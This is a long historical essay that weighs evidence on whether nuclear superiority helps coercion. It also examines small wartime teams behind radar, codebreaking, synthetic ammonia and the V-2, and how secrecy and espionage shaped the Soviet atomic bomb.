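Sechser and Fuhrmann argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing other states to meet demands. A nuclear weapon cannot seize a province or free a hostage, and the international reaction to using one would do the user more harm than most demands are worth. They tested the argument on 210 compellent threats made by nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1918 to 2001. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their 2017 book, gives the detailed results. It counts a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger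 did not have to use force.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. Challengers that had the bomb while their target did not, as the United States did until 1949, succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for all others. In 1968, for example, North Korea did not give in to American threats over the captured spy ship *Pueblo*. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann put the chance of success at 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for others. That difference is not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that the bomb hurts a challenger's chances, though they give no sign that it helps.

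Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which he divided into 52 pairs of opponents, and found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to get what they wanted. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* reports that these states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

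In Kroenig (2013), a blog post defending this work, he explains that superiority lowers the expected cost of a nuclear war, so the superior state can run a greater risk of one. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a state gains *V* if it stands firm and its opponent backs down, loses *C* if war breaks out, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. If *p* is the chance of war, it should stand firm as long as

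(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*, or equivalently *p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*).

With *V* at 1 and *C* at 99, the state should accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. Kroenig's advantage arises because a larger arsenal could destroy some enemy weapons before launch. If this cut *C* to 49, the acceptable risk would rise to 2 per cent. But an opponent whose *C* is still 99 and who cares three times as much about the dispute should accept a risk of about 3 per cent, so it would hold out longer despite its smaller arsenal.

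The two sides disagree largely because Sechser and Fuhrmann count threats, while Kroenig counts crises from the widely used International Crisis Behavior database. *Standoffs* cites an estimate that about 85 per cent of its entries involve no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers who rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had tried to coerce the other. The database also doesn't separate successful threats from successful wars. Many studies treat the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat because Iraq had ignored the American ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

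The comparisons differ too. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare states that have the bomb with states that do not, while Kroenig compares large arsenals with smaller ones. Both could be right about their own comparison, but that doesn't fully reconcile them, because Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested arsenal size and found no effect.

Kroenig's main objection is that in some of their statistical models, states with less nuclear or conventional power make successful threats more often, which he considers so implausible that the data must be at fault. A less drastic explanation is that weak states may make threats only when they expect to win, while strong ones may ask for more. If a strong state demands a province, a weak one demands a village, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal but the strong state has gained more.

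Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of bias and did not find it. Nuclear challengers made demands about territory or leadership in 51 per cent of their threats, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. But these categories are coarse, since a village and a province both count as territory. A reviewer in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* also argues that ambitious states and those in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build the bomb. Comparing them with other states may therefore understate what the weapon does for them.

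Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin reanalysed the same crisis database with a better measure of superiority. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) describes how they tested stricter definitions, counting a state as superior only if its arsenal was two, ten or fifty times as large as its opponent's. When one extra weapon was enough to count as superior, superiority seemed to help, as Kroenig had found. The advantage disappeared once they required at least twice as many weapons. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 per cent of the time. They suggest that weaker states show more resolve because their survival is more often at stake.

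This is a serious problem for Kroenig's argument, since a real advantage should grow with the size of the gap. But there are few very lopsided crises, and the percentages could change a lot if historians judged a handful of them differently.

Downes and Glaser criticise both camps for testing the wrong thing. They found no nuclear signal in 44 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. They also searched for nuclear compellent threats made since 1945 and found only ten, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, but because three plausibly succeeded, nuclear compellence can't be dismissed altogether.

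None of these datasets contains much evidence about the American monopoly. In each of Kroenig's 52 pairs, both states had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann leave out demands made during wars, which excludes Japan, and their lists of threats by nuclear states include no American threat before 1961. Downes and Glaser found only one nuclear compellent threat from the monopoly years, the one against Japan.

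One good explanation for the success of the American nuclear threat against Japan is that Japan's leaders did not know the bomb existed. Governments usually consider an opponent's weapons before entering a dispute, and those most likely to give in stay out of it. A state still resisting when a nuclear threat comes has therefore already decided that the stakes justify the danger. Japan had no chance to make that calculation. After Hiroshima every government knew about the bomb, so on this account the United States could use this part of its advantage only once.

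The argument over nuclear superiority continues because it affects how many weapons the United States builds. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress endorsed a significant nuclear build-up. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and the policies based on it dangerous. "Incoherent" is too strong, since the calculation above shows how superiority could help, but the evidence that it has helped much in practice is weak.

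### Deterrence and small arsenals

The American monopoly lasted four years, but nuclear weapons changed relations between states for much longer. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to avert them. Only the United States had the bomb when he wrote, but he expected other countries to get it.

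The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can win a war in any useful sense. Extra weapons then bring little advantage, because the smaller arsenal can already destroy everything its opponent values. This argument depends on the smaller arsenal surviving an attack. Nuclear states put some missiles on submarines and keep others mobile to help them survive.

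The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that deterrence can work even before the two sides are evenly matched. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and far more than it had during its monopoly, but the Soviet Union could hit back. President John F. Kennedy compromised to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, publicly promising not to invade the island and privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to Downes and Glaser, he believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war whose damage to the United States would far outweigh anything at stake.

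Relative to their size, weak states gained the most from this change. In late 2001, after a terrorist attack on its parliament, India sent 800,000 troops to the border with Pakistan, a far smaller country with its own nuclear weapons. India did not invade, and Pakistan made only superficial concessions, which it soon withdrew. Other pressures also held India back, so the case does not prove that Pakistan's arsenal prevented a war. But an Indian government planning an invasion had to take that arsenal into account.

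A small arsenal gives a country much less protection if an enemy thinks it can destroy the weapons before they are used. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but during fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border in 1969, Soviet leaders believed they could destroy China's few weapons in a single strike. Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China's leaders took the danger seriously and agreed to resume border talks, although they conceded nothing in them.

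Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may deter attacks but doubt their value for forcing concessions from other states. The experience of small nuclear states fits that distinction. North Korea is one of the poorest countries in the world, and its arsenal has not brought it control of South Korea, but the arsenal has made an American invasion far more dangerous. That danger remains however many more warheads the United States has.

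## Which other small teams changed the balance of power?

Several other technologies of the two world wars also began with a few specialists. They include microwave radar, the breaking of German ciphers, the V-2 rocket and a process for making ammonia from air. Each then needed thousands of builders, and their effects on the balance of power differed. Radar and codebreaking helped the Allies win the Second World War. Ammonia kept Germany fighting in the First World War, though it still lost, and the V-2 helped Germany very little in the Second.

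### Radar and the cavity magnetron

Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes. In 1939 Britain's chain of coastal stations used waves at least 10 metres long and could detect high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away. Sets small enough for an aircraft used 1.5-metre waves, which spread so widely that the echo from the ground hid any target farther away than the aircraft's height. Even a small antenna can focus 10-centimetre waves into a narrow beam, but no available device produced them with enough power. Mark Oliphant, whose later trip to America helped speed up the bomb, wanted his physicists at the University of Birmingham to generate one kilowatt at that wavelength.

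Most of Oliphant's team worked on the klystron. John Randall and a graduate student, Henry Boot, ended up working together because neither had much else to do (Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*). In one afternoon in November 1939 they settled the basic design of their cavity magnetron, a copper block with a ring of cavities around a central hole. A magnet makes electrons from a central wire curve past the cavity openings, which sets up radio oscillations in the cavities, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle produces a note. On 21 February 1940 the first one produced 400 watts, about a hundred times what earlier devices had produced at the same wavelength.

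This prototype had wax seals and needed a vacuum pump running constantly. Eric Megaw's team at GEC, a British electrical company, turned it into something an aircraft could carry. Part of the solution came from Paris, where Henri Gutton had developed a better cathode, the component that emits electrons. His superior, Maurice Ponte, brought samples to London in early May 1940, days before Germany invaded France. By August the magnetron produced 10 kilowatts. It therefore had two originators, or about five counting Megaw, Gutton and Ponte.

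Others had the main idea before the Birmingham team. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) calls the device a simultaneous invention. Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States applied for a patent on a four-cavity version in 1934. Two physicists in Leningrad got 300 watts from theirs in 1936–37, and a Japanese team reached 500 watts in April 1939, ten months before Birmingham's first test. There is no sign that the Soviet Union used its magnetron in a radar set. Japan had a design much like the British one by 1941 but lacked the factories and magnet material to make it in quantity.

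Redhead writes that Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons, but Blanchard and colleagues cite patents from 1935 and 1938 by engineers at the German firm Telefunken. The patents show that German engineers had the idea, though Germany still had no high-power version.

Britain had the best magnetron in 1940 but not enough factories. Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, proposed giving Britain's military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with production, and Winston Churchill approved the plan in August. Tizard's mission showed the magnetron to American officials in Washington on 19 September. The US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wrote in his diary that it let the Americans start two years ahead of where they were. Samuel was among the Bell experts who met the visitors in New York two weeks later. Bell had held a patent on the basic idea for years but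 had not made a powerful radar transmitter from it.

The Americans then built on a scale that Britain could not match. Their Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people and designed almost half of the radar used in the war, according to the American Institute of Physics. Brittain (1985), a historian of technology, puts American spending on radar at more than $2 billion, a little more than the bomb cost. Britain's two main manufacturers had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941, and North American factories had made well over a million by the end of the war.

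Germany found a magnetron in a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam on 2 February 1943, and set up a committee within three weeks. Bauer (2009) follows the committee's work through its minutes in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*. Its engineers understood the device and quickly copied it, but in June two firms together were making about six a week. By September bombing had destroyed the main workshop, and the committee was hoping for five a month from the other firm. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the Allied lead in radar at two or three years. By 1943 that lead depended much more on manufacturing capacity than on knowing how the magnetron worked.

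### Codebreaking

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, an electrical machine whose rotors changed how it substituted letters at every keystroke. To read the messages, a codebreaker needed to know the rotors' wiring and that day's settings. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring, with help from documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. He and two colleagues, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, then found ways to recover the settings, and for a time the Poles could read about three-quarters of Enigma messages.

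Poland gained almost nothing from this. Germany changed its procedures in 1938, and the Poles could not afford the extra machinery they now needed. They gave all their work to Britain and France in the summer of 1939, a few weeks before the German invasion. Even a full supply of decrypts would not have given Poland the tanks and aircraft to stop the German army.

Britain's codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, grew to about 9,000 staff, three-quarters of them women. The mathematicians Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman improved on the Polish methods and designed machines called bombes to search for each day's settings. Most German networks changed their settings daily, and each network's had to be broken separately. Other staff translated the messages and worked out what they meant. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues wrote directly to Churchill because they could not get enough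 clerks and machine operators, and he told his staff to give them whatever they needed. The work depended on thousands of people who were easier to find than these four experts.

A codebreaking team can lose its lead suddenly. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its cipher machines, and Bletchley could not read the U-boats' main cipher again until December. In *Black May*, a history published by the US Navy, Samuel Cox (2018) partly blames this gap for the tripling of Atlantic convoy losses between late 1941 and late 1942. The US Navy responded by building its own bombes, the machines used to break the cipher, in a programme with the same priority for resources as the atomic bomb. The Germans also had good codebreakers, who read British convoy messages until June 1943.

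The best evidence that codebreaking mattered comes from 1941. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) records a lecture on the subject by Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley. U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June. Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June, the Admiralty began steering convoys away from the submarines, and losses fell to 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. Germany had also moved a third of its operational U-boats to the Mediterranean, but he credits that largely to Ultra (intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers) as well, because Germany sent them to protect supply ships that decrypts had helped the British to find.

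Knowing the enemy's plans was much less useful without the forces to act on them. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German attack on Crete in advance and still lost the island, although they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. Later that year, decrypts helped British forces sink up to half of the ships supplying the German army in North Africa. When German aircraft neutralised the British base on Malta, the British continued to receive decrypts but could no longer make good use of them. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in an interview reported by MyJoyOnline that intelligence cannot win a war on its own because "you have to have force".

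The Allies combined radar and codebreaking against U-boats in the Atlantic in the spring of 1943. U-boats sank 567,000 tons of shipping in March, but by 24 May their losses were so heavy that Germany withdrew them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a successor to the Radiation Laboratory, credits radar on aircraft with the reversal. It compares 117 Allied ships lost in November 1942 with nine in September and October 1943. This comparison overstates radar's effect, because the U-boats had only just begun to return in large numbers that autumn.

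Hinsley credits Ultra with an enormous part in this victory, while Cox thinks that Allied intelligence on the U-boats was weaker in May 1943 than at any other time in the war. Cox is more convincing about that month. Hinsley himself says that by March there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid, so the escorts had to fight them. In early May, 10-centimetre radar picked up all 26 attempts to attack one convoy. Long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers and new weapons also mattered, and American shipyards were building ships faster than Germany could sink them. *Numbers are Essential*, a study of those months, points out that most historians have been reluctant to name one decisive factor.

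#### Did codebreaking shorten the war by years?

Hinsley thought that Ultra had certainly shortened the war by one year and perhaps by two, according to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*. He called it a "war-shortener", not a "war winner". The newspaper *The National* mentions historians who put the figure as high as four years. Ferris said in the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley was important but "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". He and Hinsley therefore agree that it did not win the war, and the argument is mostly about how many years it saved.

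Nobody can measure how many years the decrypts took off the war. Records show which decrypts reached which commander and what he did next, but an estimate also requires guessing how the whole war would have gone without them. Hinsley called this kind of history difficult and even dubious, though he thought it necessary. Without the decrypts, the Allies could have built more escorts or postponed other campaigns, and the Soviet army would still have been advancing from the east.

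The atomic bomb is another reason to doubt the longer estimates. The war in Europe ended in May 1945, and the first bombs were ready that summer. For the war to last until 1947 or 1949, the United States would have had to hold back for years a weapon it had begun building because of Germany. A delay of several months to a year seems plausible, but four years does not. Even a short delay might have affected the balance of power, because if the Allies had landed in France a year later, the Soviet army might have met them much farther west.

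### Ammonia from air

Explosives and fertilisers both need nitrogen in a chemically reactive form. Around 1900 the main source was sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs, and chemists had no cheap way of separating them. The most promising reaction combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions. High pressure increases the yield of ammonia because four molecules of gas become two. Low temperature also increases the yield but makes the reaction far too slow, so a practical process needs great pressure, moderate heat and a catalyst to speed it up. In July 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed representatives of the chemical company BASF an apparatus that worked at nearly 200 times atmospheric pressure. It made roughly a cupful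 of ammonia every two hours.

If Haber had not worked out how to make ammonia, someone else probably would have within a few years. The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier had tried the same reaction under pressure in 1901 and given up after an explosion. Walther Nernst, a German rival, was also studying it under pressure, and his public criticism of Haber's measurements pushed Haber to improve them.

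BASF took four years to get from the laboratory to a factory, a step as hard as the original synthesis. Haber's catalyst, osmium, was too rare for industry, so a team under Alwin Mittasch ran about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances before settling on a form of iron. Hot hydrogen also weakened the steel reactors until they burst. Carl Bosch, who led the project, solved this with a soft iron lining inside a steel shell with small holes that let the hydrogen escape. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913. Haber later won a Nobel Prize for the synthesis, and Bosch shared another for high-pressure methods.

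BASF had built Oppau to make fertiliser. When war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and the army soon began to run short. Bosch promised the government that BASF would convert its ammonia into nitrates for explosives, and Oppau was doing so in quantity by mid-1915. The state then helped pay for a much larger plant at Leuna, which opened in 1917. By the end of the war the two plants were making about half of Germany's nitrogen compounds.

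The common claim that Germany would have run out of ammunition by 1915 or 1916 without Haber and Bosch is probably too strong. Germany had captured a large stock of nitrate at Antwerp, got ammonia from coke ovens, and used another industrial process to make a nitrogen compound called cyanamide. The army also took nitrogen from farmers, which led to poorer harvests and hunger. The new process probably made its biggest difference in 1917 and 1918, when Leuna was running. Without it, Germany might have had to choose between shells and bread even sooner.

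No other country made ammonia this way on a large scale until the 1920s, so Germany's lead lasted about eight years. But its enemies had little need to catch up during the war, because they could still ship nitrate from Chile. The advantage let Germany hold out longer but did not bring it victory. Chile suffered the most lasting loss of power. Taxes on nitrate exports had supplied about half of the government's revenue before the war, and synthetic ammonia destroyed most of that trade within a generation.

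### The V-2

The V-2, the first large guided ballistic missile, began with a few dozen enthusiasts. In 1932 the German army hired Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old member of an amateur rocket society, to work under an artillery officer, Walter Dornberger. By the early 1940s their research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast had several thousand staff. The rocket first flew successfully in October 1942. No other country had a comparable weapon or a way to shoot it down.

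From September 1944 Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2 rockets, mainly at London and Antwerp. Each carried a warhead of about a tonne and often missed its target by several kilometres, so it was useless against anything smaller than a city. The whole campaign delivered a little over 3,000 tonnes, whereas about 1,100 British bombers dropped almost 5,000 tonnes on Dortmund on a single day in March 1945. The rockets killed roughly 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died in the concentration camp whose inmates had to build them.

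Some estimates put the cost of the V-2 above that of the American atomic bomb. The historian Michael Neufeld has given a much lower figure, about half a billion dollars at the time, but this burdened Germany's smaller economy about as heavily as the bomb burdened the American one. By either estimate, the V-2 was a terrible use of resources, because the same engineers and materials could have gone into fighter aircraft, which Germany badly needed.

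Access to a ruler doesn't ensure that a small group is right. Like the scientists who persuaded Roosevelt's government to build the bomb, the German rocket engineers reached their country's leader. In July 1943 Dornberger and von Braun showed Hitler a film of a launch, and he gave the rocket top priority.

The V-2 became important only after Germany's defeat, when the United States and the Soviet Union used captured rockets and engineers to start their own programmes. The rocket also needed a nuclear warhead, which Germany did not have and which made a miss of several kilometres matter far less. By the 1960s both countries had missiles that could cross an ocean in about half an hour, and these became central to the balance of power between them.

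### What separated success from failure

| Case | Originators | Effort that followed | Lead | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | Two, or about five with GEC and the French | Almost 3,900 people at one American laboratory; over $2 billion in US spending | Two to three years | Helped the Allies to win |
| Codebreaking | Three in Poland, then a small group at Bletchley | About 9,000 staff at Bletchley; a costly US bombe programme | Months at a time, with gaps | Saved many ships in 1941 and probably shortened the war |
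| Synthetic ammonia | Two | Four years of work at BASF, then two giant plants | About eight years | Helped Germany to fight on; ruined Chile's nitrate trade |
| V-2 rocket | A few dozen | Thousands of staff and forced labourers; half a billion dollars or far more | No rival during the war | Very little for Germany; later the basis of American and Soviet missiles |

The length of a technological lead is a poor predictor of the outcome. Germany had the longest leads in the table, in ammonia and rockets, but lost both world wars. The Allies repeatedly lost their lead in codebreaking, but it was very valuable while they held it.

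An urgent need was a better guide to whether a technology would matter than powerful backing. Britain needed to find submarines and night bombers, and Germany needed nitrates, so they immediately used each new device or factory to address a problem that was already causing deaths. The V-2 had powerful backers, but there was no military job it could do better than bombers.

The United States and Japan had similar magnetron designs in 1941, but only the United States had the industrial backing to make a million of them. Industrial backing also explains why the inventors' own country did not always gain the most. Britain gave away its lead in radar because it could not exploit it alone. That was a sensible trade for a country in danger of losing a war, but Britain still ended the war much weaker relative to the United States than it had started.

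The armed forces also had to be able to use the decrypts, which most helped commanders who had ships and aircraft within reach and had learned to act quickly on secret information. Hinsley notes that British commanders in North Africa took some time to become good at this, and lost the port of Tobruk in the meantime.

### Selection bias

These cases, like any list of the people who shaped the atomic bomb, leave out those who tried and failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 small teams set out to build a decisive technology. Of these, 100 have a pressing use for it, industrial backing and capable armed forces, and ten of those 100 succeed. One of the other 900 also succeeds. Ten of the eleven successful teams therefore had all three advantages, and someone who reads only about the successes could easily conclude that teams with these advantages usually succeed, even though 90 per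 cent of them failed.

The magnetron offers rare evidence of how many inventors are forgotten for each one remembered. Blanchard and colleagues report that companies filed about 2,000 magnetron patents between 1920 and 1945, but hardly anyone now remembers more than a handful of the inventors. Even Oliphant, who knew exactly what he wanted, put most of his team on the klystron rather than the magnetron. In November 1939, nobody could have predicted that Randall and Boot would succeed.

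Failed projects can look just as promising at the start. In 1924 the inventor Harry Grindell Matthews offered the British government a "death ray", but he never showed that it worked. British radar grew out of an official 1935 enquiry into whether radio waves could disable aircraft. Calculations showed that they could not, but that they might detect aircraft. The V-2 is in the table only because it flew and had famous successors. A rocket programme that spent as much but never launched anything would be much less well known, though it would be equally good evidence about what small teams can do. The atomic bomb is a better case in this respect because all five powers that tried to build one left records of their attempts.

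Secrecy can also hide successes. Ultra remained secret until the 1970s, so for about thirty years the standard histories omitted it from their accounts of victories it had helped to win. A list of influential small teams drawn up in 1965 would have left out Bletchley Park.

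## How long can secrecy and know-how hold rivals back?

A state with a new technology can try to hide three things from its rivals: that the technology is possible, how it works, and the skill of making it. Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. Spies had already told the Soviet Union much about how it worked, and soon supplied a detailed description. Skill was harder to steal, so Soviet engineers had to develop their own. They tested a bomb four years after the Americans, and shortages of uranium and industrial capacity probably delayed them more than American secrecy did.

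### Physicists who censored themselves

Physicists tried to keep the bomb secret before any government did. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists found the idea of secret science alien and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. When he raised the matter again in New York in January 1939, just after the discovery of fission, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

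Szilard nearly succeeded that spring, as the historian Spencer Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a pact under which physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival American group in Washington. But Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused and cabled in April that his opinion was "to publish now".

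He refused partly because he believed in open science and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. Mistakes on the American side also hurt the proposal. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for almost two months, and an American news service wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. Smyth also blames the publication of an American letter, sent to a journal before all the Americans had joined the pact. The plan needed every important laboratory to take part, so one refusal ended it. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany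 were soon writing to their governments about uranium.

A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one predicting that reactors could make plutonium. Fermi protested but kept quiet about a promising measurement of graphite. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain complained. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee to read papers on fission before publication, and within weeks it was censoring the whole American field. The editors of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, withheld sensitive papers during the war. APS News (2024) traces some of these papers through letters in the journal's archives.

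A few physicists with no legal powers made a whole branch of science secret. They could do it because Germany was overrunning France. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

### Did the graphite secret matter?

Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement is the best candidate for a secret that changed the war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water. German physicists rejected graphite after a discouraging measurement of their own in January 1941. They relied instead on heavy water from a single large plant in occupied Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. Weart thinks the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his result.

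One reason for doubt is that the Germans seem not to have noticed similar information when it was public. According to Ord, Soviet physicists worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in *Physical Review* in 1940. The Soviets also overlooked public information, missing the Berkeley paper on neptunium for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium.

There is also a good case that Germany's problem was the graphite itself, although Ord repeats the usual story that the Germans simply mismeasured it. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) used the wartime reports and modern data to recalculate Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen's experiment. Bothe and Jensen had overestimated how strongly their graphite absorbed neutrons by about a fifth, and most of the error came from a figure for carbon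 measured at Columbia in 1935, which Fermi used too. Even after correction, the German graphite contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American graphite that eventually worked.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the main impurity, boron, within a few months. The German army knew this by February 1942 but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Graphite is made from coke, and Germany was so short of coke that it could not make enough steel. The Americans solved the same problem in 1942 because a company in Pennsylvania had found an unusually pure petroleum coke and the government let the project commandeer a manufacturer's output.

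Park and colleagues' account suggests that secrecy mattered much less. Publishing Fermi's figure might still have sustained German interest in graphite, because it matched one that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939. But Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and publication would not have replaced it.

### The secret that a bomb was possible

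Ord considers the fact that atomic weapons were feasible one of the most important secrets, because governments were reluctant to spend a fortune on something that might never work. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a government and a programme costs 4. If the government sees a one in four chance of success, the expected value is 2.5 and it should not pay. Once another state has exploded a bomb, the chance is close to one and the expected value rises to nearly 10, well above the cost, even though the government has learned no physics in the meantime.

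Censorship can reveal the research it is meant to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving with the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to scientists and Soviet leaders in 1941 and 1942. He addressed one letter to Stalin, though the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. From September 1941, Soviet intelligence had a summary of Britain's MAUD report, so the government did not depend on Flerov.

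When a state uses a new weapon in public, its rivals learn that it works. Stalin had known about the American bomb project during the war, but the bombing of Hiroshima had a larger effect. Only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, did he sign an order giving a Soviet bomb top national priority. Physics Today (1996) reports that speakers at a conference on the Soviet programme thought he had not grasped the bomb's political importance until then.

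The United States then published much of the science itself. The Smyth Report, released six days after Hiroshima, described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. Groves expected scientists to talk once they went home, so he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. The report left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal inwards. By Ord's account, the report would have helped most countries a lot but the Soviets only a little, because they already knew much of it and used it mainly to check their spies' information. A deletion in the second printing did help them. It removed a sentence about a problem with reactors, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line learned which problem the Americans wanted to hide.

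### What the spies were worth

Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent the Soviets the summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists were learning what it said. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed on a very detailed account of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, had independently described it to the Soviets. In 2019 historians identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, whose role had been hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

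Ord lists only seven main sources for Soviet atomic espionage, not counting couriers. Several of them, including Fuchs and Hall, helped to build the bomb, but they may have changed the balance of power more by spying than by their work on it. Soviet recruiters rarely offered them money and had more success with appeals to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time.

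Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, could not tell his colleagues that the stolen papers existed. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes the historian David Holloway as saying that Kurchatov instead suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let others do the work independently. This must have slowed the work, but it also gave Soviet physicists practice that they would not have got from copying. The political leaders were in no hurry before Hiroshima, partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had doubts.

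Espionage is usually said to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions estimates of about two years. The higher figure rests mainly on plutonium, because Soviet physicists learned from spies in March 1943 that a reactor could make material for a bomb and might otherwise not have known until August 1945.

That calculation assumes that a lack of knowledge was what held the Soviets back. According to a RAND study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any in the world, so somebody there might well have thought of plutonium before 1945. Knowing about reactors was also of limited use without the materials to build one, and The New York Review of Books explains that heavy water and uranium were both scarce during the war. Kurchatov said that uranium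 captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. If the uranium alone saved a year, the lower estimate for espionage looks more plausible, because the Soviets could not have made full use of designs obtained early until they had enough uranium.

American security still failed badly. Ord finds that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even in wartime and from a guarded desert laboratory.

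### Five states and their first bombs

Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb as its trigger and is far more powerful.

| State | First fission bomb | Years after the United States | First fusion bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953, or 1955 by a stricter definition |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 |
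| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 |

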